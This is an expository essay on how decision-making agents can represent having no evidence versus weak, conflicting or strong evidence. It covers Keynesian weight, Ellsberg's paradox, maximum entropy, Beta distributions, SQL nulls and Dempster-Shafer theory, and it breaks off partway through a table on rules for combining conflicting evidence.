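# Representing unknown versus low-confidence beliefs in decision-making agents

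## No evidence and weak evidence

Decision theory usually describes an agent's beliefs by its *credences*. A credence is how likely the agent thinks a proposition is, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It does not measure how much evidence the agent has, so an agent with no evidence can have the same credence as one with a little or a great deal. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for about a century over whether this difference in evidence should affect what an agent does, and over how to represent it.

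Suppose three agents must estimate how likely a method for repairing a machine is to succeed the next time it is used. N has seen no trials of the method, W has seen two successes in four trials, and S has seen fifty successes in a hundred. All three can answer 0.5. W and S base this on the success rate they observed. N has no reason to favour success over failure, so it gives both the same credence, following the principle of indifference.

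Suppose the next four repairs all succeed. If W and S use the observed share of successes as their credence, W moves to 6/8, or 0.75, and S to 54/104, about 0.52. N had no earlier share to update, so its new credence depends on these four repairs and on whatever it assumed before them. W's original 0.5 was a *low-confidence belief*, supported by some evidence, but so little that more could easily change it. N had *no evidence*, meaning that none of its information counted for or against any answer.

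### Balance, weight and specificity

The classic statement of this distinction is in the economist John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes argued that the probability of a conclusion depends on the *balance of evidence*, which is how far the evidence favours one answer over another. He called the amount of relevant evidence behind an argument, whichever way it points, its *weight*. He described weight metaphorically as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as the difference between them. If each trial counts as one unit (a crude measure that Keynes did not propose), the difference is zero for all three agents, while the sum is 0 for N, 4 for W and 100 for S.

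The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow will not be windy. Someone who hears it has a lower credence in wind than before, and more evidence on the matter. Weight also has no direction of its own. Evidence that brings an agent nearer to proving that the method works brings it equally near to disproving that the method fails, so Keynes gave a proposition and its denial the same weight. (Lawyers often use "weight of evidence" for what is here called balance, as Peden warns.)

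Keynes doubted that weight could generally be measured. He thought two arguments for the same conclusion could always be compared if one used all the evidence of the other and more. The evidence of N, W and S can be compared this way if W's four trials are among S's hundred. If W had watched four repairs on the machine in question, and S a hundred repairs on other models, there might be no answer to whose evidence weighs more.

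Keynes called it untenable to say that S's 0.5 is more likely to be correct than W's. For him a probability is a relation between evidence and a conclusion, and 0.5 can describe that relation as accurately for four trials as for a hundred. If the next repair succeeds, that does not show that either agent was mistaken. He also denied that greater weight is the same thing as a smaller margin of error, although the two often go together. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier given the example of a bag of red and black beans in unknown proportion. A sample of 1,000 beans, half of them red, supports a firmer estimate of that proportion than a sample of two, one of them red. But Keynes gave a counterexample to show that more evidence does not always narrow the margin of error. Suppose that a quantity may be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with the lower values more probable, and that new evidence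 rules out 6 and 7. There is now more evidence, but the remaining values can be more widely spread than before.

In 2005, the philosopher James Joyce added a third property of evidence to balance and weight. He called it *specificity*, meaning how narrowly the evidence picks out an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with a biased coin. It is specific information that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, but unspecific information, however well established, that its rate of heads is between two thirds and one.

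Specificity helps answer an objection to Keynes's claim that new relevant evidence always adds weight. Peden asks us to imagine an urn of 100 lottery tickets, 90 red and 10 blue. With no reason to expect one ticket over another, the probability of drawing blue is 0.1. Then we learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is at least 0.2 and may be as high as 1. We now have more evidence but can no longer give a single probability. Peden, following the philosopher Brian Weatherson, concludes that weight has fallen. We can equally define weight as the amount of relevant evidence and say that weight rose while specificity fell. The second definition is more useful here because it distinguishes having too little evidence from having evidence that leaves too many answers open.

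It seemed plausible to Keynes that someone choosing a course of action should consider weight as well as probability, but he found it "difficult to think of any clear example". His closest example was the decision whether to find out more. He wrote that when knowledge is slight and can grow, the best course will often be to acquire more of it, but he could see no principle for deciding when further inquiry is no longer worth the trouble.

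### What "low confidence" can mean

An agent's report of low confidence may mean that its credence is close to one half, or that it has little evidence for its belief. Keynes tried to prevent a similar confusion in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he added a footnote explaining that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and referred the reader to his earlier chapter on weight.

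S has a credence of one half based on a great deal of evidence, whereas an agent who has seen three successes in three trials may have a high credence based on very little. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) gives a real example of the first kind in Barack Obama's 2011 decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama had evidence for his belief and praised the work of his intelligence teams, but still called it "a 55/45 situation".

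People tend to say "I am 90% sure" when they are thinking of their own knowledge, and "there is a 90% chance" when they are thinking of a process that could turn out either way. Psychologists call missing knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty and chance variation *aleatory* uncertainty. This distinction is related to the one between low and high weight but does not match it exactly, because an agent can also have little evidence about a chance process. For example, W does not know the method's success rate, and even someone who knew the rate could not tell whether the next repair would work.

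### Four states behind one number

Agents with quite different evidence can therefore have the same credence of 0.5 that the next repair will succeed, and still have reason to act differently. The difficulty of gathering more evidence and the harm a mistake would do can outweigh any of these reasons.

Because N has no evidence, it has a strong reason to look or ask before acting, if looking takes little time or effort. If N must act immediately, its 0.5 serves as a *default*, a value that N or its designer chose without evidence from the case at hand, so N has a reason to prefer reversible actions.

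W's weak evidence also favours looking. But W has seen two successes and two failures, so unlike N it can rule out both that the method never works and that it always works. Their shared number does not reflect this difference. W therefore has some reason to try the method on a small scale while keeping count of the results, and to change its mind readily.

Conflicting evidence differs from weak evidence because an agent may have plenty of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evidence can be balanced because there is not enough of it or because different pieces favour different hypotheses. Suppose one workshop reports 45 successes in 50 repairs and another reports 5 in 50. The pooled record is 50 in 100, the same as S's, but an agent with these reports would be unwise to settle for an even chance on the next repair. The workshops presumably differ in some way, perhaps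 in the age of their machines or the skill of their staff, and an agent that learns which workshop its own case resembles could move to a credence near 0.9 or near 0.1. Another hundred repairs, split between the workshops as before, would probably leave the total near one half, so it is more useful to find out why the reports disagree.

S, finally, has strong evidence of an even chance. Further trials of the same kind will hardly change its credence, so it can only accept or refuse the risk according to the stakes. Fox and Ülkümen make the general point that search can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, while an agent facing chance can only learn the relative frequencies and choose accordingly. S should still keep in mind that a steady overall rate of one half may combine two workshops with different rates. Its evidence establishes the combined rate for the kind of repairs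 it has seen, and an agent that could sort those repairs by some cause might do better.

There is some experimental evidence that people adjust their behaviour in this way. If two buttons pay out at different rates, someone who believes in a hidden pattern has reason to keep switching between them, whereas someone who believes the payouts are random should find the better button and stay with it. In a study by Schul and colleagues (2007), described by Fox and Ülkümen, participants predicted where a target would be. They were more likely to stay with the best option when told that chance had placed the target than when told that a person with a motive to deceive had placed it.

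### Ellsberg's urn

In all of these cases except S's, the agent can do something about its ignorance. The best-known argument that weight matters comes from a case where the agent cannot. Keynes had already compared an urn containing equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn containing them in unknown proportion. He said that the probability of drawing white was one half for both, but that the weight was greater for the first. Forty years later, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) turned the comparison into a question about bets.

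The version that philosophers and economists discuss most involves an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in a proportion that the chooser does not know and cannot investigate. Someone will draw one marble at random, and each bet pays either 1 or nothing.

| Bet | Red (30 marbles) | Blue (unknown share of 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
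| I: red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| II: blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| III: not blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IV: not red | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People first choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. Many prefer I to II and IV to III. Both times they take the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one third for red (I) and two thirds for not red (IV).

No single probability function can produce these preferences in an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning one that ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the agent's probabilities of red, blue and yellow. Every bet pays the same prize, so the agent prefers whichever bet is more likely to win. Preferring I to II therefore requires *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r* and contradicts the first requirement.

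A chooser who is pessimistic about blue might set *b* at 1/4, which leaves 5/12 for yellow. Bet I (1/3) then beats bet II (1/4), which fits a preference for I, but bet III (3/4) also beats bet IV (2/3), because lowering the probability of blue raises that of yellow. If the chooser sets *b* at exactly 1/3, both pairs are tied. Such a person might still pick I and IV without contradiction, so the contradiction arises only for people who strictly prefer the known chances. Slightly raising the prizes of II and III would distinguish the two kinds of chooser, because the indifferent one would switch to those bets.

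The pattern violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom in the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Under this principle, an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same amount on yellow, and so do III and IV. If we cover up the yellow column, the second choice is identical to the first.

Ellsberg claimed that many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's axioms in such cases, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly. He called these situations *ambiguous*, and a dislike of them is now known as ambiguity aversion. People who think this behaviour is rational commonly represent the chooser's beliefs with a credal set (a set of probability functions) and add a decision rule that penalises bets whose value varies across the set.

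The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ambiguity aversion robust though by no means universal, citing Camerer and Weber (1992) and Fox and Tversky (1995). It adds that Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) found results suggesting that it is rarer than most writers assume. At the high end, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) report in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that about 80% of the subjects in an experiment by Halevy (2007) were averse to ambiguity.

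The preference for known over unknown proportions depends heavily on how the experiment is set up. When Fox and Tversky asked separate groups to price a bet on either an urn with known proportions or one with unknown proportions, the preference for the known urn shrank or disappeared, as Fox and Ülkümen report. People seem to mind missing knowledge mostly when something draws their attention to it. In the same research, participants who knew little about the stock market became more reluctant to bet on an unfamiliar share once they heard that financial analysts were making the same choice, even though their evidence about the share had not changed. These results make it hard to read the Ellsberg pattern as a direct response to the weight of evidence, since the preference can change when the weight does not.

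Halevy's data raise a further doubt, since they suggest that aversion to ambiguity may come less from missing evidence than from trouble with compound lotteries. In these lotteries, which he also offered his subjects, the prize is a ticket in another lottery and all the probabilities are known. A person can reduce a compound lottery to a simple one by multiplying the probabilities. By Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account, 84% of the subjects failed to treat the two as equivalent, and 95% of those who failed were averse to ambiguity. Among the subjects who did reduce the lotteries, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein speak of people who "could not multiply", but the subjects' choices don't establish that, because a person may be able to do the calculation and still dislike a gamble in two stages.

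Their own explanation is that people misapply a sensible rule of thumb. Outside the laboratory, whoever offers a bet has often seen something the other party has not, or can influence the result. A used-car buyer is wise to assume this. A person who is equally suspicious of the urn acts as if somebody will fill it after hearing the choice. They expect no blue marbles if they bet on blue, and sixty if they bet against it. Bet II then wins with probability 0 and bet III with probability 1/3, while I and IV keep their 1/3 and 2/3. This person prefers I to II and IV to III, yet has a definite probability for everything. The earlier proof does not apply to them because it assumed that the probability of blue was the same for every bet.

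On this view, avoiding unknown odds is right when someone can manipulate them and a mistake when nobody can. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the basic experiments cannot distinguish their explanation from a taste for known odds, and they call the pattern irrational on other grounds. They count a choice as rational if the chooser does not regret it after seeing it analysed, a kind of test Ellsberg thought his choosers passed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the analysis must also cover sequences of choices, where the same preferences can lead a person to let money already spent influence a later decision, or to turn down free information. Someone who accepts that reply has a reason to value bets at N's 0.5 and S's 0.5 alike when neither can learn more. But the reply gives no reason for N to act without looking for more evidence when it can, and Keynes thought the most plausible use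 of weight was in deciding whether to look.

The suspicious rule of thumb also has legitimate uses. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the economist Richard Zeckhauser's advice to investors that, when the probabilities are hard for either side to assess, it may be enough to compare one's knowledge with the other party's. If the seller of the repair method offers N a bet on the next repair, N should ask how many trials the seller has watched.

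## What a single probability can record

In the standard Bayesian account, an agent has a single probability function, which gives a number to every proposition the agent can consider. When the agent learns that *E* is true, its new credence in *X* is its old credence in *X* and *E* together, divided by its old credence in *E*. This is called conditionalisation. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who rejected the account, described it in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) as the "strict Bayesian" view that a rational agent must calculate expected utilities from one probability function. On this account, N must have a credence that the next repair will succeed before it has seen any trials, so it needs a rule for choosing one.

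### Equal shares and maximum entropy

Under the simplest rule, the principle of indifference, an agent with no reason to favour any of *n* possibilities over the others gives each a probability of 1/*n*. N got its 0.5 from this rule.

The principle does not cover an agent with partial information. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general rule, the principle of maximum entropy. It uses a measure from Claude Shannon's work on information theory:

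H(P) = −Σ P(ω) log P(ω)

The sum runs over the basic outcomes ω. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally probable. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence. He argued that any other choice would assume information the agent does not have. *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2023) gives the example of an experiment with four possible outcomes, where the agent knows only that the first has a probability of 0.1. The other three share the remaining 0.9, and entropy is highest when each gets 0.3. With no information, the rule makes all outcomes equally probable, as the principle of indifference does.

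Williamson defends the rule on the grounds that beliefs guide actions, so an agent that leans towards one outcome without evidence exposes itself to avoidable losses. If he is right, it is prudent for N to act on 0.5, but nobody could tell from that number how little N knows.

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the possible answers, and a great deal of evidence can support an even spread. Defenders of precise credences often reply that a credence of 0.5 in a yes-or-no question is suspended judgement, because no other credence has as much entropy. But S's credence has the same entropy (one bit), and S has seen a hundred trials. An agent that has seen three successes in three trials, and whose credence in success is 0.8, has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. If entropy measured ignorance, this agent would be less ignorant than S. *Certainly Strange* (De Wolff, van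 Rooij and Kwisthout, 2021) argues that entropy and ignorance are fundamentally distinct, although researchers often use one as a substitute for the other.

### How the description changes the answer

Both principles need a list of possibilities or a scale to spread the probability over, and the result depends on which list or scale the agent uses. Suppose N must also estimate how long the repair will take, and knows only that it takes between one and four hours. If N spreads its probability evenly over the hours, the probability of finishing within two hours is 1/3. But N could just as well describe the job by its speed, which lies between 0.25 and 1 repair per hour. Finishing within two hours requires a speed of at least 0.5, and speeds from 0.5 to 1 cover two thirds of the range, so an even spread over speeds gives a probability of 2/3.

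If *X* has a uniform distribution, 1/*X* does not. A uniform distribution over times becomes a density over speeds *y* proportional to 1/*y*², which favours low speeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from climate science, where how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls are inversely related and describe essentially the same thing.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses this to argue that agents with a single probability function cannot properly suspend judgement. He proposes two conditions for an agent that suspends judgement about *X*. First, it should also suspend judgement about a symmetrically related quantity such as 1/*X*. Second, it should not be more confident that *X* lies in one interval than in another of the same length. An agent with a single function that is not more confident in either interval must be equally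 confident in both, so the second condition forces a uniform distribution over *X*. The distribution over 1/*X* is then not uniform, so the agent has not suspended judgement about 1/*X*, which violates the first condition. A strict Bayesian must therefore reject one of the conditions or deny that a rational agent can suspend judgement about a continuous quantity.

Some Bayesians see no need for suspended judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this view with William James, who held that people are free to believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) describes a disagreement about an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion. Some philosophers allow any credence between 0 and 0.7 that a ball drawn at random is blue, while others object that choosing one number from that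 range would be arbitrary. If the first group is right, N could have answered 0.2 as rationally as 0.5, which makes it even harder to infer N's evidence from its answer.

Ordinary lists of possibilities raise the same difficulty as continuous quantities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger on the street who pulls three things out of a bag. The first and last are tubes of toothpaste, one regular-sized and one travel-sized, and the second is a live jellyfish. He asks how confident we should be that the next item will also be toothpaste. He contrasts this with whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. We have very little evidence about that either, but our credence should clearly be close to 0.5. The bag has no obvious symmetry like the one between even and odd, so the principle of indifference doesn't seem to help.

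Maximum entropy gives an answer for the bag, but the answer depends on the agent's vocabulary. If the agent divides the possibilities into toothpaste and everything else, the probability of toothpaste is 1/2. If it has separate words for regular-sized and travel-sized tubes and no word for both, it has three possibilities, and the probability of toothpaste is 2/3. Elga still concludes, from an argument about sequences of bets, that perfectly rational agents have precise credences. His conclusion allows more than one credence to be rational on the same evidence.

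Williamson replies to this kind of objection that an agent's language is not arbitrary. Languages evolve to help people represent the world and reason about it efficiently, so their distinctions are implicit evidence about the world. He also cites a proof that, for one class of inferences, languages with different predicates give the same result for any sentence that both can express. That proof does not settle the toothpaste case, because the two languages build the statement about toothpaste from different basic terms.

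This reply is partly right, since mechanics would probably not sort repairs into successes and failures if nearly all of them ended somewhere in between. But people also draw distinctions for practical reasons. A manual may list twelve ways for a repair to fail so that mechanics can respond to each, and N would be unwise to infer that failure has a probability of 12/13. Ordinary language also cannot settle the choice between hours per repair and repairs per hour, since people use both. If Williamson is right, N's 0.5 reflects some evidence, so it is a poor example of how to represent having no evidence.

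Researchers also disagree about what equal probabilities commit an agent to, even when they accept the same list of possibilities. Snow (2013), in *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief*, points out that an agent with three equally probable alternatives is already more confident in "the first or the second" than in the third. On Snow's definition, an ignorant agent would not rank these two options. Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, accepts the ranking but not the numbers. He imagines Indiana Jones facing ten chests, one of which contains treasure. Filomeno argues that Jones should be more confident in a group of three chests than in a single chest, but has no warrant for giving each chest a probability of 0.1. This advice applies only to agents who know what the possibilities are, so it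 does not cover an agent guessing what a stranger keeps in a bag.

### Beta distributions for the three agents

A Bayesian can also answer that we have considered only part of N's probability function, which can include credences about the method's long-run success rate as well as a credence about the next repair. A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown chance, such as this rate. For a success rate θ, statisticians commonly use a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), with a density proportional to θ^(*a*−1) (1−θ)^(*b*−1). Its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the agent's credence that the next trial will succeed. Each success adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*. These rules assume that the rate stays the same across trials.

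Suppose all three agents start with Beta(1,1), which gives every success rate from 0 to 1 the same density. N has seen nothing, so it keeps Beta(1,1). W has seen two successes and two failures, which gives it Beta(3,3). S has seen fifty of each, which gives it Beta(51,51).

| Agent | Distribution | Credence in success now | Credence after one more success | Probability that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
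|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.20 |
| W | Beta(3,3) | 0.5 | 4/7 = 0.571 | 0.37 |
| S | Beta(51,51) | 0.5 | 52/103 = 0.505 | 0.96 |

W's credence moves a little less than the observed share of successes does. Four more successes would raise W's credence to 7/10 instead of 6/8, because the flat starting distribution acts like two extra trials, one success and one failure.

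The agents here differ in *resilience*, a term introduced by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Wolfgang Schwarz defines it as "invariance under conditionalisation", so a credence is resilient if it stays much the same when the agent learns more. S's 0.5 is highly resilient and N's is not. EA Forum's *Credal resilience* adds that new information is usually worth more to an agent whose credence has low resilience.

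We can see the difference without waiting for new evidence. The probability of two successes in a row is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. For N, this is 1/2 × 2/3, or 0.333. It is 0.286 for W and 0.252 for S. N should therefore be willing to pay about a third more than S for a ticket that pays 1 if the next two repairs both succeed. So a single probability function can record how much evidence an agent has, although the probability it gives for the next repair succeeding does not.

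Resilience is relative to what the agent might learn. Schwarz gives the example of someone who understands the mechanics of a coin toss. Information about the weather will not change this person's credence in heads, but learning the exact initial conditions of the toss would make them certain of the result. Similarly, S's credence is resilient to more trials of the same kind, but may not be to the discovery that the method only works on newer machines.

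A credence can also have low resilience even when it rests on plenty of evidence. The agent with conflicting reports has records from two workshops, one with 45 successes in 50 repairs and the other with 5 in 50. If it pools the records, it gets S's Beta(51,51). If it keeps them separate, as Beta(46,6) and Beta(6,46), and thinks its own machine is equally likely to be at either workshop, its credence in success is still 0.5. But if the next repair succeeds, the machine is probably at the better workshop, and the agent's credence that another repair there will succeed rises to 0.80. N's credence rises only to 0.667 after a success, although N has seen no trials before it and this agent has data from a hundred.

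An agent's distribution can widen as it gathers evidence, so a narrower distribution does not always mean more evidence. An agent that starts from Beta(1,1) and sees nine successes has Beta(10,1), with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If it then sees three failures, it has Beta(10,4), with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The sum of *a* and *b* is a better guide to the weight of evidence in this simple model, because it rises by one with every trial.

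### What the flat distribution assumes

The Beta model separates the three agents only because it gives N a starting distribution. An agent that holds Beta(1,1) has some definite opinions, even though the distribution looks neutral. For instance, it is 90% sure that the method fails more than one time in ten, and it gives a probability of 1/11 to ten successes in a row, but N has no evidence for either opinion.

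The choice of description matters here too. N could spread its probability evenly over θ², the chance that two repairs in a row both succeed, instead of over the success rate θ. This gives θ the distribution Beta(2,1), whose mean is 2/3, so N would report 0.667 before seeing any trials.

N could instead apply the principle of indifference to whole sequences of results. Ten repairs can turn out in 1,024 ways, and N could give each a probability of 1/1,024. Its credence in the next success would then stay at 0.5 whatever the earlier results, so N would never learn anything about the method by conditionalising. This 0.5 would be more resilient than S's, even though no evidence supports it. Williamson's account avoids this result by requiring credences to match what the evidence shows about actual success rates. N would then learn because its observations limit which probability functions it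 may adopt.

Even people who accept maximum entropy disagree about where to apply it. In *Invariant Equivocation*, Landes and Masterton compare Williamson's approach, which chooses the admissible probability function with the highest entropy, with Masterton's, which finds the highest-entropy density over the admissible functions and averages the functions using that density. If N knows nothing about the next repair, both approaches give 0.5. If N learns only that the chance of success is at least 0.6, Williamson's approach gives 0.6, the permitted value closest to 0.5, while Masterton's gives 0.8, the midpoint between 0.6 and 1.

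How much the starting distribution matters depends on the evidence that follows. It strongly affects N's response to its first observation. One success would take N's credence to 0.75 if it began with Beta(½,½), but only to 0.524 if it began with Beta(10,10). The same choice has little effect on S's credence, which after one more success would still be between 0.504 and 0.505 with either distribution. Beta(1,1) is a reasonable default when an agent must start somewhere, provided that nobody later mistakes its consequences for what the agent has learned.

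### One price for three states of evidence

Someone who accepts the whole Beta model may still want to treat N and S differently when neither can learn anything more. The model gives no reason to do so. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next repair succeeds and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is the average of all the possible success rates, weighted by the agent's distribution:

E = ∫ θ f(θ) dθ = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

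This is 0.5 for all three agents. The rest of the distribution does not affect the calculation, because an agent that makes only one repair has no chance to use what it learns.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resilience distinguishes an agent's credences about a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, but cannot justify preferring to bet on the fair one. A theorist could adjust expected values for resilience, though this would depart from orthodox Bayesianism as much as using credal sets does. People who think the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn are a mistake will not want such an adjustment, because they think the equal prices are correct.

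A strict Bayesian also cannot decline both sides of a bet. If buying the ticket has an expected gain of *e*, selling it at the same price has an expected gain of −*e*, so at least one side is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unsatisfactory because an agent that really suspended judgement would be unwilling to bet at any odds. In practice, a Bayesian can reasonably decline both sides if the dealer charges a margin that makes them unattractive, or may know something the agent does not. These reasons don't apply when N must decide whether to run an untested repair on its own machine, because nobody is taking the other side. N still has only 0.5 to use in its expected-utility calculation.

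### Hypotheses outside the model

So far N has known what the possibilities are but lacked evidence about which one is true. Following earlier work in decision theory, Filomeno calls this *classical ignorance*, and calls it *total ignorance* when the agent does not know the possibilities either. A second-order distribution does not help with total ignorance, because it only covers the hypotheses someone has put into the model.

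Suppose the repair method succeeds fifty times in a row and then fails fifty times in a row. An agent that began with Beta(1,1) now has Beta(51,51), like S, and is about 96% sure that the success rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. Anyone reading the log would suspect that something changed halfway through, perhaps a new batch of parts. The agent cannot reach that conclusion by conditionalising, because every hypothesis in its model has a constant success rate. After the first fifty trials it was almost certain that the rate was above 0.9, and the fifty failures only lowered its estimate to a half.

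Adding a hypothesis in which the rate changes lets a single probability function detect the change. But the designer has to think of that hypothesis, and there will always be others that nobody has thought of. De Wolff and colleagues argue more generally that a Bayesian learner cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because it would have to compare the probabilities of concepts in its model with those of concepts missing from it, which is impossible by definition. They conclude that Bayesian models of human learning have no principled way to explain how people realise they need a new concept.

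A modeller can always add a catch-all. Snow calls the basic alternatives atoms, and allows one of them to be "none of the other atoms are true". N might give this catch-all a probability of 0.1. But to update that number, N would need to know how probable a given run of results would be if the catch-all were true. The catch-all does not imply any particular pattern of successes and failures, so N would have to make up this probability as well.

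Shafer (2022) describes a different way to extend a model, by adding new events without giving them probabilities. The larger model is then imprecise, and some quantities may have only upper and lower expected values. In the repair case, N could include a bad batch of parts as a possibility without having to say how likely it is.

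## Representations that mark missing evidence

A second-order distribution can record how much evidence an agent has, but N still has to start from a distribution that no evidence supports. Other formats represent missing evidence separately. The simplest is a single marker in a database, and the most expressive is a set of probability functions. More expressive formats capture more of the difference between N, W and S, but are harder to update and act on.

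### Nulls and truth values

Relational databases mark a missing value with a *null*. Suppose a workshop keeps a table of repairs, with a column for whether each one succeeded. If nobody recorded a result, that cell contains a null, which anyone who later finds the result can replace. Edgar Codd, who invented the relational database, proposed handling nulls with a three-valued logic, in which a condition can be true, false or unknown. SQL, the standard language for querying these databases, uses this logic.

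The rules for combining the three values match those the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. "Unknown and false" is false, because a conjunction with one false part is false whatever the other part is. "Unknown or true" is true for a similar reason. "Not unknown" is unknown, and so are the remaining combinations that include unknown.

These rules sometimes lose information. Every completed repair either succeeded or did not, but a query for repairs that "succeeded or did not succeed" leaves out those whose outcome is null. The logic evaluates the two halves separately and gets unknown for each, so the whole condition is unknown. SQL returns only rows for which the condition is true.

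SQL's average function skips nulls and returns a null if there are no other values to average. If N, W and S each query their own records for a success rate, N gets a null, while W and S both get 0.5. The null distinguishes no evidence from some evidence, but the averages don't show that W has four trials and S has a hundred. A null is also ambiguous, since it can mean that nobody recorded the result, that nobody has attempted the repair yet, or that there will never be a result because the owner scrapped the machine. Codd later proposed separate marks for values that are missing and values that do not apply.

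A null also cannot show that sources disagree. In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap described a logic for a computer that receives information from sources that may contradict each other. For each statement, the computer records whether any source has asserted it and whether any source has denied it. New reports can add to this record but never remove anything from it. Each statement therefore has one of four values: told nothing, told true, told false or told both. N has been told nothing about whether the repair method works on a particular model of machine. An agent that has heard one workshop say it works and another say it doesn't has been told both.

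Belnap's computer counts "A and B" as asserted if sources have asserted both parts, and as denied if a source has denied either part. Suppose it has been told nothing about A and has been told both that B is true and that B is false. It then records "A and B" as told false, with no sign of the contradiction about B. This correctly records what the sources imply, but an agent would be unwise to treat it as an ordinary false statement. The four values also have no degrees, so fifty workshops saying yes and one saying no are recorded the same way as one workshop on each side.

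### Belief masses

Dempster-Shafer theory can represent degrees of missing evidence. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer used it in 1976 to model a person's beliefs. The agent starts with a list of possible answers, called the *frame* and written Ω. It then divides one unit of belief among sets of answers, whereas a probability function divides it among single answers. The share given to a set A is its mass, m(A). Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, describes this as the part of the agent's belief that supports A without supporting anything more specific. The mass on Ω itself is called the *ignorance mass*.

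Two numbers then describe the support for A:

bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty sets B contained in A

pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that overlap with A

The *belief* in A counts only the mass that already supports A. The *plausibility* of A also counts mass that could come to support A if the agent learned more.

In Smets's example, a witness in a murder case testifies that the killer is a man. We give the witness a 0.7 chance of being reliable, and before the testimony we had no more reason to suspect a man than a woman. A standard calculation gives a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 that the killer is a man. Smets instead puts 0.7 on "a man" and 0.3 on Ω, because an unreliable witness tells us nothing about the killer's sex. "A man" then has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, while "a woman" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3. He thinks the extra 0.15 would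 be relevant only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

An agent with no evidence puts all its mass on Ω. This *vacuous belief* gives every possible answer a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Smets justifies it by imagining three sheets of paper, A, B and C. Each has a proposition on it that we cannot see, and exactly one proposition is true. We have no reason to believe A more than B or C, or to believe "A or B" more than C, so all of these should have the same degree of belief, α. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the belief in A plus the belief in B, so α ≥ 2α, and α must be 0. Three equal probabilities would instead make "A or B" twice as probable as C, a ranking that Snow said an ignorant agent would not make.

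Dubois, Prade and Smets (1996) conclude that expressing partial ignorance about an event takes two numbers, because the representation of total ignorance should not depend on how many alternatives there are. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, uses this idea to define belief as vacuous if every event that is neither certain nor impossible has the same value, whatever the list of possibilities. Dempster-Shafer theory and a credal set containing every probability function can meet this condition, but no single probability function can.

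When the agent learns that some answers are false, it moves each mass onto the answers that remain. If the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, the witness's 0.7 supports "Phil or Tom". When the agent learns that Phil is innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom. Smets named his version the *transferable belief model* after this step.

The designer has to decide how much mass four successful trials should receive, because the theory has no rule for this. Smets does offer a rule for filling gaps, the principle of minimal commitment, which is never to give a set more support than the evidence justifies. Suppose a mechanic's belief that the pump is at fault is 0.3, and her belief that it is the valve or the cable is 0.5. If we know only this and want to adopt her beliefs, the remaining 0.2 should stay on all three parts together. Sometimes, however, no single assignment of masses is the least committed.

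### Conflicting reports

To combine two independent pieces of evidence, the agent multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second, and assigns the product to the answers that both sets have in common. Suppose one workshop's report puts 0.9 on "the method works on this model" and another's puts 0.9 on "it does not work", with the remaining 0.1 on Ω in each report. The products are 0.09 for "works", 0.09 for "does not work" and 0.01 for Ω. The remaining 0.81 comes from combining "works" with "does not work", which have no answer in common. The three main rules differ in how they treat this 0.81.

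| Rule | Works | Does not work | Ω (ignorance) | Empty set (conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's, as Shafer used it | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0 |
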